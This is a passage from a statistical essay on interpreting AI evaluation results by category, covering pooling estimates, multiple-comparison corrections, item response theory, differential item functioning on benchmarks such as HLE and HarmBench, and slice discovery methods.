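For a single category, Fisher's exact test makes that comparison by asking how often a random draw of 20 from the 400 results would contain at least as many failures. The worst category, with 5 failures in 20 against 35 in the other 380, gets a p-value of 0.039 before any correction. The comparison should be with the other items and not with the overall rate, because the overall rate includes the category itself:

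category rate − overall rate = (1 − n/N) × (category rate − rate in the rest)

Comparing a category with the overall rate understates its gap from the other items, because the overall rate includes the category itself. The effect is small for a category with 5% of the items, but for Django, which makes up 46% of SWE-bench Verified, it would understate the gap by almost half.

People also use a fixed bar without noticing when they test two groups separately and compare which results are significant. For example, in a 2025 trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) checked whether people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was significant in the group without AI (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020) but not in the group with AI (1.84,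 p = 0.075). The odds ratios are nearly the same, and the direct test of a difference between the groups gave p = 0.90, so these results don't show that reasoning ability matters only to people without AI help.

A poor baseline can do more damage than a poor correction. *LLM GerryMandering* also tested two rules with different baselines. One compared each combination of attributes with the most privileged combination, and the other checked whether adding a second attribute changed the model's answers more than the first did alone. Both raised a false alarm in every dataset that had no planted effect, and only about 1% of their flags were correct.

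### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple testing affect whether a category's failure rate is judged significant, but they don't change the estimated rate. After any of them, the table still lists a 25% failure rate for the worst category, and readers will remember that number. Partial pooling changes the estimates by pulling each category's raw rate toward the overall rate, most strongly for categories with little data.

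The usual model for failure rates is the beta-binomial. It assumes that the categories' true rates come from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). The number of failures in a category then follows the binomial distribution at its own true rate. After x failures in n prompts, the best estimate of that rate is the posterior mean:

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

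In effect, the model adds a + b imaginary prompts, including a failures, to each category's real results. Suppose earlier rounds of the 400-prompt test suggest a Beta(4, 36) distribution. Its mean is 10%, and true failure rates typically lie about 5 percentage points from it. The worst category's estimated failure rate is then (4 + 5)/(40 + 20) = 15% instead of 25%.

| Failures | Raw rate | Estimate with Beta(4, 36) |
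|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 100% | 12.2% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 2 in 20 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 5 in 20 | 25% | 15.0% |
| 50 in 200 | 25% | 22.5% |

After pooling, a category with one prompt can no longer top the list because of a single failure, while the estimate for a category with 200 prompts stays close to its observed rate. Under the model, the worst category's true failure rate has a 95% chance of lying between 7% and 25%, and an 87% chance of being above 10%, up from 44% before the test. This is a reason to look at the category again, but it is far from showing that a quarter of such prompts would fail.

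### Estimating the spread between categories

A category's high raw failure rate is probably real and needs little pooling if the true rates vary widely across categories, but it is probably noise if they hardly vary.

The simplest way to estimate the spread is to subtract the variance expected by chance from the observed variance between categories. The remainder estimates the variance due to real differences. In the example, the observed variance of the failure counts is 34/19 = 1.79, and chance alone predicts 1.80. The difference is slightly below zero, and since a variance can't be negative, the estimate is zero. Each category's estimated failure rate therefore becomes 10%. This method uses the same information as the chi-square test, because the estimate is positive only when the chi-square statistic exceeds its degrees of freedom.

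An alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the a and b that make the whole table of counts most probable. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a version that can combine several beta distributions, in case the true rates form clusters. They applied it to individual tasks with repeated attempts, where the statistical problem is the same. In 104 pairings of a model with a benchmark, they used five attempts per task to predict results over 60 attempts. Pooling reduced the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points on a science test with 3,600 tasks, and from 12.9 to 4.8 on a math collection with 30 tasks, compared with using each task's raw success rate. The models and the difficulty also differed, but a spread estimated from thousands of groups should be more reliable than one estimated from a few dozen. On the smaller collections, direct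 estimates were usually better once there were enough attempts to make them.

The example has only twenty categories, so its estimate of zero spread is somewhat doubtful. If the true rates followed Beta(4, 36), a table at least as even as this one would appear about one time in six. We therefore can't tell from the table whether 10% or 15% is the better estimate for the worst category. A fully Bayesian analysis handles this uncertainty by putting a prior distribution on the spread and averaging over the values that fit the data reasonably well. Its estimate would normally be above 10%.

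A prior that carries too much information can determine the result regardless of the data. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate pooling with two simulated models. Model B is truly better on a task with 200 questions, and the two are equal on two much larger tasks. An ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, while their Bayesian interval correctly favors B. But their prior for each model carries as much weight as 4,000 questions, and it is centered on a score of 52.5% for B and 50% for A. The posterior formula puts B about 1.3 points ahead on average, and it would still put B about 1.2 points ahead if both models had given the same number of correct answers. A team that takes its prior from earlier rounds should check what result the prior gives without the new data.

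### The case for pooling over correction

Gelman and colleagues argue that pooling should usually replace corrections for multiple comparisons. They rarely believe that two groups have exactly the same true rate, so they see little point in controlling how often a test wrongly rejects that hypothesis. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. A Bonferroni correction leaves a noisy estimate unchanged and widens the interval around it. Pooling moves the estimate to a more plausible value, which also makes false claims less likely.

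The algebra shows how strong this effect is. For two groups of similar size, pooling multiplies the z-score of their difference (the difference divided by its standard error) by

1/√(1 + σ²/τ²)

where σ² is the sampling variance of each group's rate and τ² is the variance of the true rates. With 20 prompts per category and Beta(4, 36), σ is 6.7 points and τ is 4.7, so every z-score falls by 43%. Unlike a Bonferroni bar, this factor doesn't grow stricter as the number of categories rises. It depends on how noisy the categories are compared with how much they really differ.

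Gelman and colleagues tested the idea by simulating an old study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied little and the measurements were noisy. With ordinary tests, 47% of 1,000 simulated studies had at least one significant difference between schools, and only 63% of the significant differences pointed the right way. With pooling, those figures were 5% and 89%. This shows that pooling protects against false alarms, but not that it outperforms a Bonferroni correction, because the ordinary tests were uncorrected. The simulation also drew the true effects from the bell-shaped distribution that the pooling model assumes, which favors pooling.

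The comparison of US states' math scores is better evidence against corrections. True differences between states are large, and pooling produced more confident claims than the official analysis, which controlled the false discovery rate. A correction keeps its threshold strict even when the groups clearly differ, while pooling adapts to how much they differ.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) deals with drug trials that report results for 10 to 30 subgroups of patients, where readers also tend to overinterpret the most extreme results. It cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict better than standard ones.

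Gelman and colleagues accept that corrections for multiple comparisons can make sense when the true differences are almost zero, as with parents' looks and the sex of their children. Pooling requires the groups to be exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason in advance to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. Harm categories often don't meet this condition. If a team knows that its cybercrime prompts are much harder than its harassment prompts, it should include difficulty in the model, so that pooling draws each category toward the rate expected for its difficulty. Otherwise pooling will make the hard category look better than it is and the easy one look worse.

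### One true outlier among ordinary categories

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide the severe local weakness a safety team is looking for. If 19 categories are ordinary and one is terrible, the ordinary ones lower the model's estimate of how much categories vary, and the model then pulls its estimate for the terrible one toward the rest. Suppose one category has a true failure rate of 40% and shows eight failures in 20. With a Beta(4, 36) prior, its estimated rate is 12/60, or 20%, half the true rate.

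The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how partial pooling can worsen the estimate for an unusual case. In its simulation of nine ordinary cases and one outlier, the James–Stein estimator, an early form of partial pooling, reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine ordinary cases. But it nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04.

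The chapter's best-known example uses 18 baseball players' batting averages over their first 45 attempts in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pooling reduced the total squared error by 72%. It lowered the estimate for the top hitter, Roberto Clemente, from .400 to .294, but he was an exceptional player and went on to hit .346. Statisticians now call this the Clemente problem. Even for Clemente, though, pooling did no worse, since the raw average was .054 too high and the pooled one .052 too low. The direction of the error can matter more in safety work, because underestimating a dangerous weakness may do more harm than overestimating it.

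One remedy is to limit how far pooling can move an estimate. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris's "limited translation" estimator follows the pooled estimate but stays within a chosen distance of the raw one. With a limit of one standard error, it predicted .334 for Clemente and lost only about 10% of the overall gain from pooling. In the 400-prompt test, the same limit would keep the category with eight failures at 33%. But the limit preserves results that are extreme through good or bad luck as well as real outliers, so it would also keep the original worst category, with five failures, at 18%, even though that category may well be ordinary.

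Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the assumption that true values follow a normal distribution. This assumption makes extreme cases almost impossible and moves every case by the same proportion of its distance from the mean. They propose distributions with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy, which pools cases near the middle slightly more than usual and gradually stops pooling as a case moves away from the group. They report smaller errors than James–Stein on the baseball data. Those data cover the same 18 players that made the problem famous, so the result illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it.

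Pooling also hides less than the objection suggests, because when categories are the same size and the estimated spread is above zero, it changes the estimates but not their order. The category with eight failures would still rank first, and under the model its true rate would have a 99% chance of being above 10%. A team that looks at this probability as well as the estimate would investigate. The danger is a spread estimated at exactly zero, which gives every category the same estimate. With small categories, it is safer to average over possible spreads, publish the raw counts next to the pooled rates, and collect more prompts for any category that stands out.

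### Pooling in AI evaluation

The biology trial shows what pooling can add and how little it can do with sparse data. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks, 77 with AI models from mid-2025 and 76 with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and no single task showed a significant difference. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, this difference was significant before correction (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, so neither result justifies concluding that AI helps with cell culture in particular.

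Hong and colleagues then fitted a model that partially pooled the tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This is more informative than five separate results of "not significant". But they chose the model after the trial, and five tasks give little information about how much tasks vary. Other models gave similar overall estimates but different ones for the individual tasks, so we can't tell from the trial which tasks AI helped with most. They also estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

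The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes models that group items into subdomains and subdomains into domains, and pull the estimates within each group closer together. In the paper's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The model estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). With so much data, pooling barely changed either estimate.

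Luettgau and colleagues say that analysts using this approach need no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything together. That holds only if the model pools by a sensible amount. In this example, their prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. For a system that fails 10% of the time, that corresponds to a spread of less than one percentage point. Thousands of items easily outweigh such a prior, but 20 prompts are too few. In the 400-prompt test, it would pull the estimate for the worst category close to 10%, almost regardless of that category's true failure rate. A very wide prior would leave the raw rates nearly unchanged and give no protection against false alarms.

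I am also wary of their rule for calling two results equivalent, which requires only that the narrower interval lie entirely inside the wider one.

With Beta(4, 36), the worst category's interval of 7% to 25% contains the interval for the whole test, about 7% to 13%. Under the rule, the two would count as equivalent, but 20 prompts are too few to tell them apart.

Luettgau and colleagues give another example using GAIA, a 165-task test of AI agents on which four models made 11,650 recorded attempts. The models solved most tasks either every time or never. An ordinary binomial model fits such results badly, so the researchers used a beta-binomial model that gives each task its own success rate.

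Other recent work is meant to limit pooling to groups that belong together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools subdomains within a domain but treats the domains as independent, so results in medicine would not affect estimates for law. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to choose a pooling model and its strength, and scores the candidates on held-out data. This is a useful check on any prior, but each category needs enough items to hold some out.

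In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) present a method for tests with many scores from an AI judge but only a few human labels per task. The method estimates each task's result separately. It uses the other tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to human labels, then corrects the estimate with the task's own labels. They warn that simply averaging the judge's errors across tasks biases the results if those errors differ from task to task. With their method, if the tasks turn out to be unlike each other, the intervals are wider but still valid. In an audit of how 12 language models answered election questions for different kinds of users, the method narrowed the intervals substantially where human labels were scarce.

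## Separating a weak domain from hard questions and low overall ability

A category's failure rate depends on the system's overall ability, the difficulty of the items and any weakness the system has in that category alone. Separating these requires results from several systems on the same items, because in one system's results a category that is hard for every system looks the same as one that is hard only for that system. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, is the usual way to analyze such results.

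### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version of IRT is the Rasch formula. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and predicts the probability P of a correct answer:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

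The two-parameter formula (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each question, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Difficulty can vary widely between subjects in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted the 2PL formula to 29 models' answers. The median difficulty was 1.65 for engineering questions and about 0.10 for computer science. A model with an ability of 0.10 would have a 50% chance of answering a typical computer science question correctly, but a 23% chance on an engineering question with the median difficulty and discrimination (0.77). The exact values depended on where the fitting software started, but engineering was consistently among the hardest subjects. We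 should therefore expect almost any model to get a low engineering score on this test.

Neither formula can represent a local weakness. Under both, the more able of two models has the higher predicted chance of success on every question, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*.

### A term for one model in one domain

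To allow for a local weakness, we can add a term δ for each pairing of a model with a domain:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b) + δ

A negative δ means the model does worse in the domain than its ability and the questions' difficulty predict, so δ, rather than the raw score, measures a local weakness. Each model's δs must average zero across domains, or they would absorb some of its overall ability. Each domain's δs must average zero across models, or they would absorb some of the questions' difficulty.

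Suppose two models take a physics test and a chemistry test, and all the questions within a test are equally hard.

| Model | Physics score | Chemistry score | Odds in physics | Odds in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 9 | 4 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

In chemistry, the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor, 2.25, for both models, although Model B's score falls by 20 points and Model A's by only 10. The Rasch formula fits all four scores with harder chemistry questions and a less able Model B. Every δ is zero, so B's larger drop is not a sign of a particular weakness in chemistry.

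Now suppose B scores 25% in chemistry. Its odds are 0.33, half of what the formula predicts, which is a gap of log(0.5) = −0.69. Of the 35 points between B's two scores, only the 15 between the predicted 40% and the actual 25% are an apparent local weakness.

Even this gap has other explanations. With only two models, the cause could be that A is unusually good at chemistry, not that B is unusually bad. The chemistry questions could also be more discriminating. If their discrimination is 1.39 times that of the physics questions, the 2PL formula fits all four scores exactly with no local weakness. Testing more models would help settle this. If others with B's overall ability also score about 25% in chemistry, the questions are the more likely cause. If they score about 40%, the weakness is specific to B. B's chemistry score would also be hard to interpret if the questions had four answer options,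 because guessing alone would produce 25%. A three-parameter version of IRT handles this by adding a minimum chance of success for each question.

The gap is also noisy because it combines four scores. The variance of the log-odds for one score is about 1/(np(1 − p)), so with 100 questions per subject the gap of −0.69 has a standard error of 0.52, which puts it well within the range of chance. With 400 questions per subject, the standard error would be 0.26. Adding comparison models also reduces the standard error. If results from many models fixed the difficulty of the questions almost exactly, only the noise in B's own scores would remain, and the standard error with 100 questions per subject would be 0.31.

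The 400-prompt test has results from only one system, so it can't show whether the prompts in the worst category are harder than the rest. Suppose the testers ran ten other systems with similar overall failure rates, and these averaged four failures in that category. The testers should then compare the first system's five failures with four instead of two, and the apparent weakness would shrink from three extra failures to one.

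### Differential item functioning

Psychologists look for the same kind of problem in individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people in one group are less likely to answer it correctly than equally able people in another. For example, a math problem that relies on the rules of baseball may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for other students who are just as good at math. A gap between the groups' average scores isn't DIF, because one group may be more able.

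*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the idea to HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests. On average, the 48 closed models in the study passed 77.6% of the prompts, and the 33 models classed as open-weight passed 50.7%. That gap doesn't show that any prompt works differently for the two groups, so the DIF test checks whether closed and open models with the same estimated ability to refuse are equally likely to pass each prompt. If they aren't, the prompt is measuring something besides refusal.

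Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used DIF to study translated benchmarks. They gave about 100 small open models the same questions in several languages and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. Because some languages are harder overall, they put the estimates on a common scale. They lined up each language with English using "anchor" questions, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question had become easier or harder in translation, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

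On MGSM, the multilingual math test, 48.3% of the tested questions had shifted significantly in difficulty, as had 31.8% on a multilingual version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. These figures would be nearer 36% and 24% as shares of all the questions, including the anchors. The standard errors may also be too small, because the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that many of its entries are variants of a few base models and therefore not independent. Still, the shifts were large, averaging more than one unit of log-odds. Some of a model's apparent weakness in Swahili, for example, may come from questions that became harder for every model in translation.

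DIF testing needs groups with many models. The HarmBench study could compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but no other named developer had enough models. A single model usually gives only one answer per question, which is not enough to test individual questions for DIF. We can combine its answers across a domain, but that amounts to estimating δ.

### When a domain score adds information

A model's score on the whole test can be a better guide to its ability in a domain than its score in that domain alone. This can happen when the domain is closely related to the rest of the test, because the total score draws on many more questions and so contains less noise.

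Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to check. The true subscore is what a test taker would average over endless questions from the domain. We can predict it either from the observed subscore or from the total, and measure the success of each prediction by the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the true subscores)

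A PRMSE of 0.5 means that the prediction accounts for half of the real variation between test takers. For the observed subscore, the PRMSE equals its reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences instead of noise. For the total, it is the squared correlation r² between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the reliability of the total. The subscore therefore adds value if

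reliability of subscore > r² × reliability of total

Suppose testers give the 400-prompt test to many systems, and the systems' true failure rates in one category have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. That equals the noise in a sample of 20 prompts, so the category score has a reliability of 0.5. If the total has a reliability of 0.95, the category score is better than the total only when r is below 0.73. With 80 prompts per category, it would be better for any r up to 0.90. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to add a significance test, since testers have to estimate all of these quantities.

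Subscores on exams for people often fail this kind of check. *Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025), a guide for test developers, shows that several subscores in real score reports are inadequate. Feinberg and Wainer (2014) write in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* that subscores usually fail because they are too unreliable or repeat what the total score already shows.

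Haberman also considered estimates that combine the two scores. These resemble partial pooling, except that they pull each domain score toward the level that the total predicts. But his test concerns average accuracy across all test takers, so the total can be the better guide for most models and still be badly wrong for one with an unusual weakness.

### Does Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities?

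HLE sorts its questions into eight domains, and readers often treat the domain scores as measures of separate abilities. Sharma and colleagues tested that assumption in a July 2026 study. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that don't require an image, and kept the 29 models with usable answers to at least 95% of them. They then dropped 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong, which left 428.

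Their main measure treats each question as a list of 29 results, one per model. If domains reflect separate abilities, questions from the same domain should have similar lists. The researchers used principal component analysis to identify the three patterns that account for most of the variation between the lists, and found that the domain labels explain 3.5% of that variation.

That small figure proves little without a baseline, so they simulated 29 models, each with a single ability, answering questions like the real ones. In these simulations, domain labels explained an average of 3.1% of the variation by chance, and more than 4.2% in only one simulation in 20. The real figure is therefore consistent with a test of one ability.

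They compared three other measures with the same kind of simulation. For the first, they removed the correlation between questions that a single ability would produce, then checked whether questions from the same domain were still more alike than questions from different domains. For the second, they compared models' abilities within each of the four largest domains with their overall abilities. For the third, they checked how similar the models' rankings were across domains.

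| Measure | Real data | Average with one ability | Percentile among one-ability simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by domain labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 75th |
| Extra similarity within domains (Cohen's d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 65th |
| Lowest correlation between domain ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36th |
| Median rank correlation between domains | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6th |

Only the last result is unusual. Model rankings varied more across domains than expected if performance depended on a single ability (p ≈ 0.006).

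To see what differences the study could have detected, the researchers also simulated models with two or three separate abilities, each covering a group of domains. The next table shows how often each measure detected these separate abilities, with a range where the two-ability and three-ability results differed.

| Correlation between the abilities | Domain labels | Similarity within domains | Domain and overall ability | Rankings between domains |
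|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one ability) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 26–37% | 9–12% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55–72% | 17–21% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72–87% | 37–57% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84–97% | 74–85% | 80–97% |

The study would probably have detected separate abilities that correlated at 0.8 or less, but it would usually have missed ones that correlated at 0.9. The domains may therefore still differ slightly.

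The ranking result is harder to explain. A median correlation of 0.43 is typical of simulated abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but the domain-label measure, which detected such abilities almost every time in the simulations, found nothing in the real data. Extra noise in the real answers probably doesn't explain this mismatch, because the one-ability simulations closely matched the real test's reliability. Individual models may have strengths and weaknesses in particular domains that don't follow the broad groups in the simulations. The simulations always grouped several domains together, so they don't show how well the study would detect a separate ability in chemistry alone.

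The analysis is also limited because it uses about a fifth of HLE's questions and a small, non-random sample of 29 models. When the researchers repeated it with seven models that had more missing answers, the share explained by domain labels rose to 4.3%. That is just above the original cutoff, but the cutoff applies only to the 29-model analysis, so the result is unclear.

The test is also least precise for the strongest models, and therefore for developers evaluating the newest ones. The precision of an IRT test at ability θ depends on the sum of a²P(1 − P) over its questions. This sum is small when a model is almost certain to pass or fail most of them. Precision on this subset peaked at an ability of −0.35 and fell sharply above zero, where only the two or three best models scored.

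### The general factor

Studies of whole benchmarks also find that models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Researchers usually study this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain the correlations between scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that the largest factor explained 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Both studies used scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

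The strength of a general factor depends partly on which models a study includes. If a study covers both tiny models and the largest ones, almost any two benchmarks will rank them similarly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is mainly a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's own data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. A developer comparing two recent models of similar size should therefore expect domain differences to matter more than the 75% suggests.

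Zhu's study also shows that a dominant factor can leave out useful information. Four of the benchmarks test economically valuable work, such as professional tasks and customer service. Standard rules for choosing the number of factors gave only one, so these four didn't form a separate ability. Zhu then left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement disappeared with tree-based prediction methods, although those fitted the data less well.

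Hardy and colleagues used a bifactor model, which allows for general and specific abilities at once. Each question depends on a general ability g and on a second ability s that only questions from the same benchmark share:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a₁g + a₂s − b

Researchers applied a bifactor model to more than 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. In predicting held-out answers from the fitted abilities, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single-factor model. But flexible models of this type still fitted well after the researchers shuffled questions between benchmarks, so the benchmark labels explain only part of the remaining pattern.

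Models with a chat template, which suggests they were trained to follow instructions, did much better on an instruction-following benchmark than their general ability predicted, while model size made little difference. Instruction training is a plausible cause, so this is good evidence that training can change performance in one area without a similar change elsewhere.

### Evidence that models differ by domain

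Uneven scores alone are limited evidence of a local weakness. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided 19 benchmarks into clusters of similar questions and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. On some benchmarks performance was very uneven, so the average was a poor summary. But their measure doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it can't show whether any model has a local weakness.

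*DEPART* comes closer to measuring δ because it isolates the differences specific to one model in one language. These differences were typically about five percentage points and made up 6.9% of the variance on language-understanding tests and 9.4% on reasoning tests. If they follow a bell curve, a model tested in about 60 languages will do at least ten points worse than expected in roughly one of them. A five-point difference is smaller than the standard error for a category of 20 prompts, so an ordinary safety test would usually miss it.

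Differences between benchmarks were larger. On the reasoning tests, how well a given model did on a given benchmark accounted for 46.3% of the variance, while overall differences between models accounted for 12.7%. This looks very different from the general factor, but the study included only seven models. The reasoning tests also mixed math problems that required written answers with multiple-choice questions, so some of the variation may come from the answer format rather than the subject.

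Luo and colleagues found large differences between models with nearly identical total scores. They studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small Phi model and a much larger DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers overall, but Phi scored 92.0% on questions about adjective order and DeepSeek scored 56.0%. On questions about geometric shapes, DeepSeek led by 55.6% to 21.6%. They chose this pair as an illustration, but the gap on the 250 adjective-order questions is about ten standard errors, too large to be chance even if they had searched all possible pairs for the most extreme one.

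A large difference can still mislead readers about its cause. On Web of Lies, a logic task with yes-or-no answers, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer, but which could be mistaken for mediocre logic.

The researchers therefore estimated each model's tendency to do better on questions with particular correct answers. Removing it from the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. They also placed models and questions on a map, where a model closer to a question is more likely to answer it correctly than the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty predict. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of held-out answers even after allowing for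 the task and the correct answer. Some differences between models are therefore real and go beyond a preference for certain answers, though they don't always follow the subject labels.

### A weakness in only one model

Factor analyses and the HLE study show whether domains form dimensions that many models share. They can't rule out a weakness that only one model has, because it doesn't create a shared dimension and the data from the other models outweigh it.

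Suppose one of the 29 models in the HLE study would normally answer 40% of the questions correctly, but its developer removed all chemistry from its training data, so it fails all 22 chemistry questions. These failures would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in the full table of results, so the domain-label measure would probably miss them. But if the chemistry questions are no harder than the others, the chance that the model would fail all 22 without a weakness in chemistry is 0.6^22, or about 1 in 76,000. That would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 29 models and eight domains.

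The HLE study may also have excluded models with this kind of problem. Safety filters caused some of the missing answers, and in several of the seven models left out of the main analysis, the missing answers were concentrated in particular domains. A model that refuses to answer biology questions has a local failure that matters to its users, even if biology isn't a separate ability across models.

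## How slice discovery methods search for weak spots

The methods described so far test categories named in advance, but a weakness may not fit any of them. The system in the 400-prompt test might handle every type of harm equally well in ordinary prose but fail when the request is in a spreadsheet. The table of 20 categories would not show this. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that search for groups of inputs like these spreadsheet requests.

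Each method takes a set of items and a record of how the system did on them, and returns one or more slices. A useful slice has a high failure rate and is coherent, meaning that its items share something a person could describe. Without the coherence requirement, a method could just return every failed item. In the example, that slice would be the 40 failed prompts, which have a failure rate of 100%, but listing them doesn't explain the failures.

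Coherence doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search could return only the 10% it got wrong, a coherent group with 0% accuracy. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) take the title of their paper, *Measurement Under Selection*, as the name for the general problem of using the same results both to choose a pattern and to measure its strength.

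### Tables with known attributes

The earliest methods searched tables in which every item already had attributes, such as a person's age and country. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which defined a slice as a combination of attribute values, such as "country is Germany and education is a bachelor's degree". Slice Finder compared the model's average loss in the slice with its average loss in the rest of the data. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the average loss is the failure rate.

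Slice Finder required a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance, because in a large table even a trivial difference can be significant. The effect size was

φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

where L_S and L_R are the average losses in the slice and in the rest, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. For significance, the program used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally large or equally variable.

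The search began with slices defined by a single attribute value. The program tested those above the effect-size threshold for significance, largest first. It reported each slice that passed and didn't divide it further. It then added one more attribute to each slice it hadn't reported and repeated the process, stopping when it had as many slices as the user wanted. On a model that predicted income from 30,000 census records, the top result was married people, a slice of 14,065 with an effect size of 0.58. The fourth was the 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103.

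### Alpha-investing

Slice Finder had no fixed number of tests to correct for, so it used alpha-investing, a method by the statisticians Foster and Stine that treats the permitted error as a budget. In an older method, alpha spending, the budget could only shrink, but alpha-investing also lets it grow, as *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) explains.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) sets out the usual rules. The budget, or wealth, starts at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Before each test, the tester chooses a significance level α_j that the current wealth can cover. The result then changes the wealth:

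- if p ≤ α_j, the test is a discovery and the wealth rises by up to 0.05;
- if p > α_j, the wealth falls by α_j/(1 − α_j).

When the wealth reaches zero, testing has to stop.

Suppose a team divides the starting budget into 20 equal parts. Each test then has a significance level of about 0.0024, almost the same as the Bonferroni threshold for 20 categories. Twenty tests without a discovery use up the budget, as would happen in the 400-prompt test, where the smallest p-value is 0.043. But a single discovery would add enough budget for 21 more tests. A more cautious team could spend half of its remaining budget on each test and never run out, although after five misses the sixth test would have a level of only 0.0007. Slice Finder instead used its whole budget on each test, assuming that the real weaknesses would come early in the queue, so no budget remains if the first test makes no discovery.

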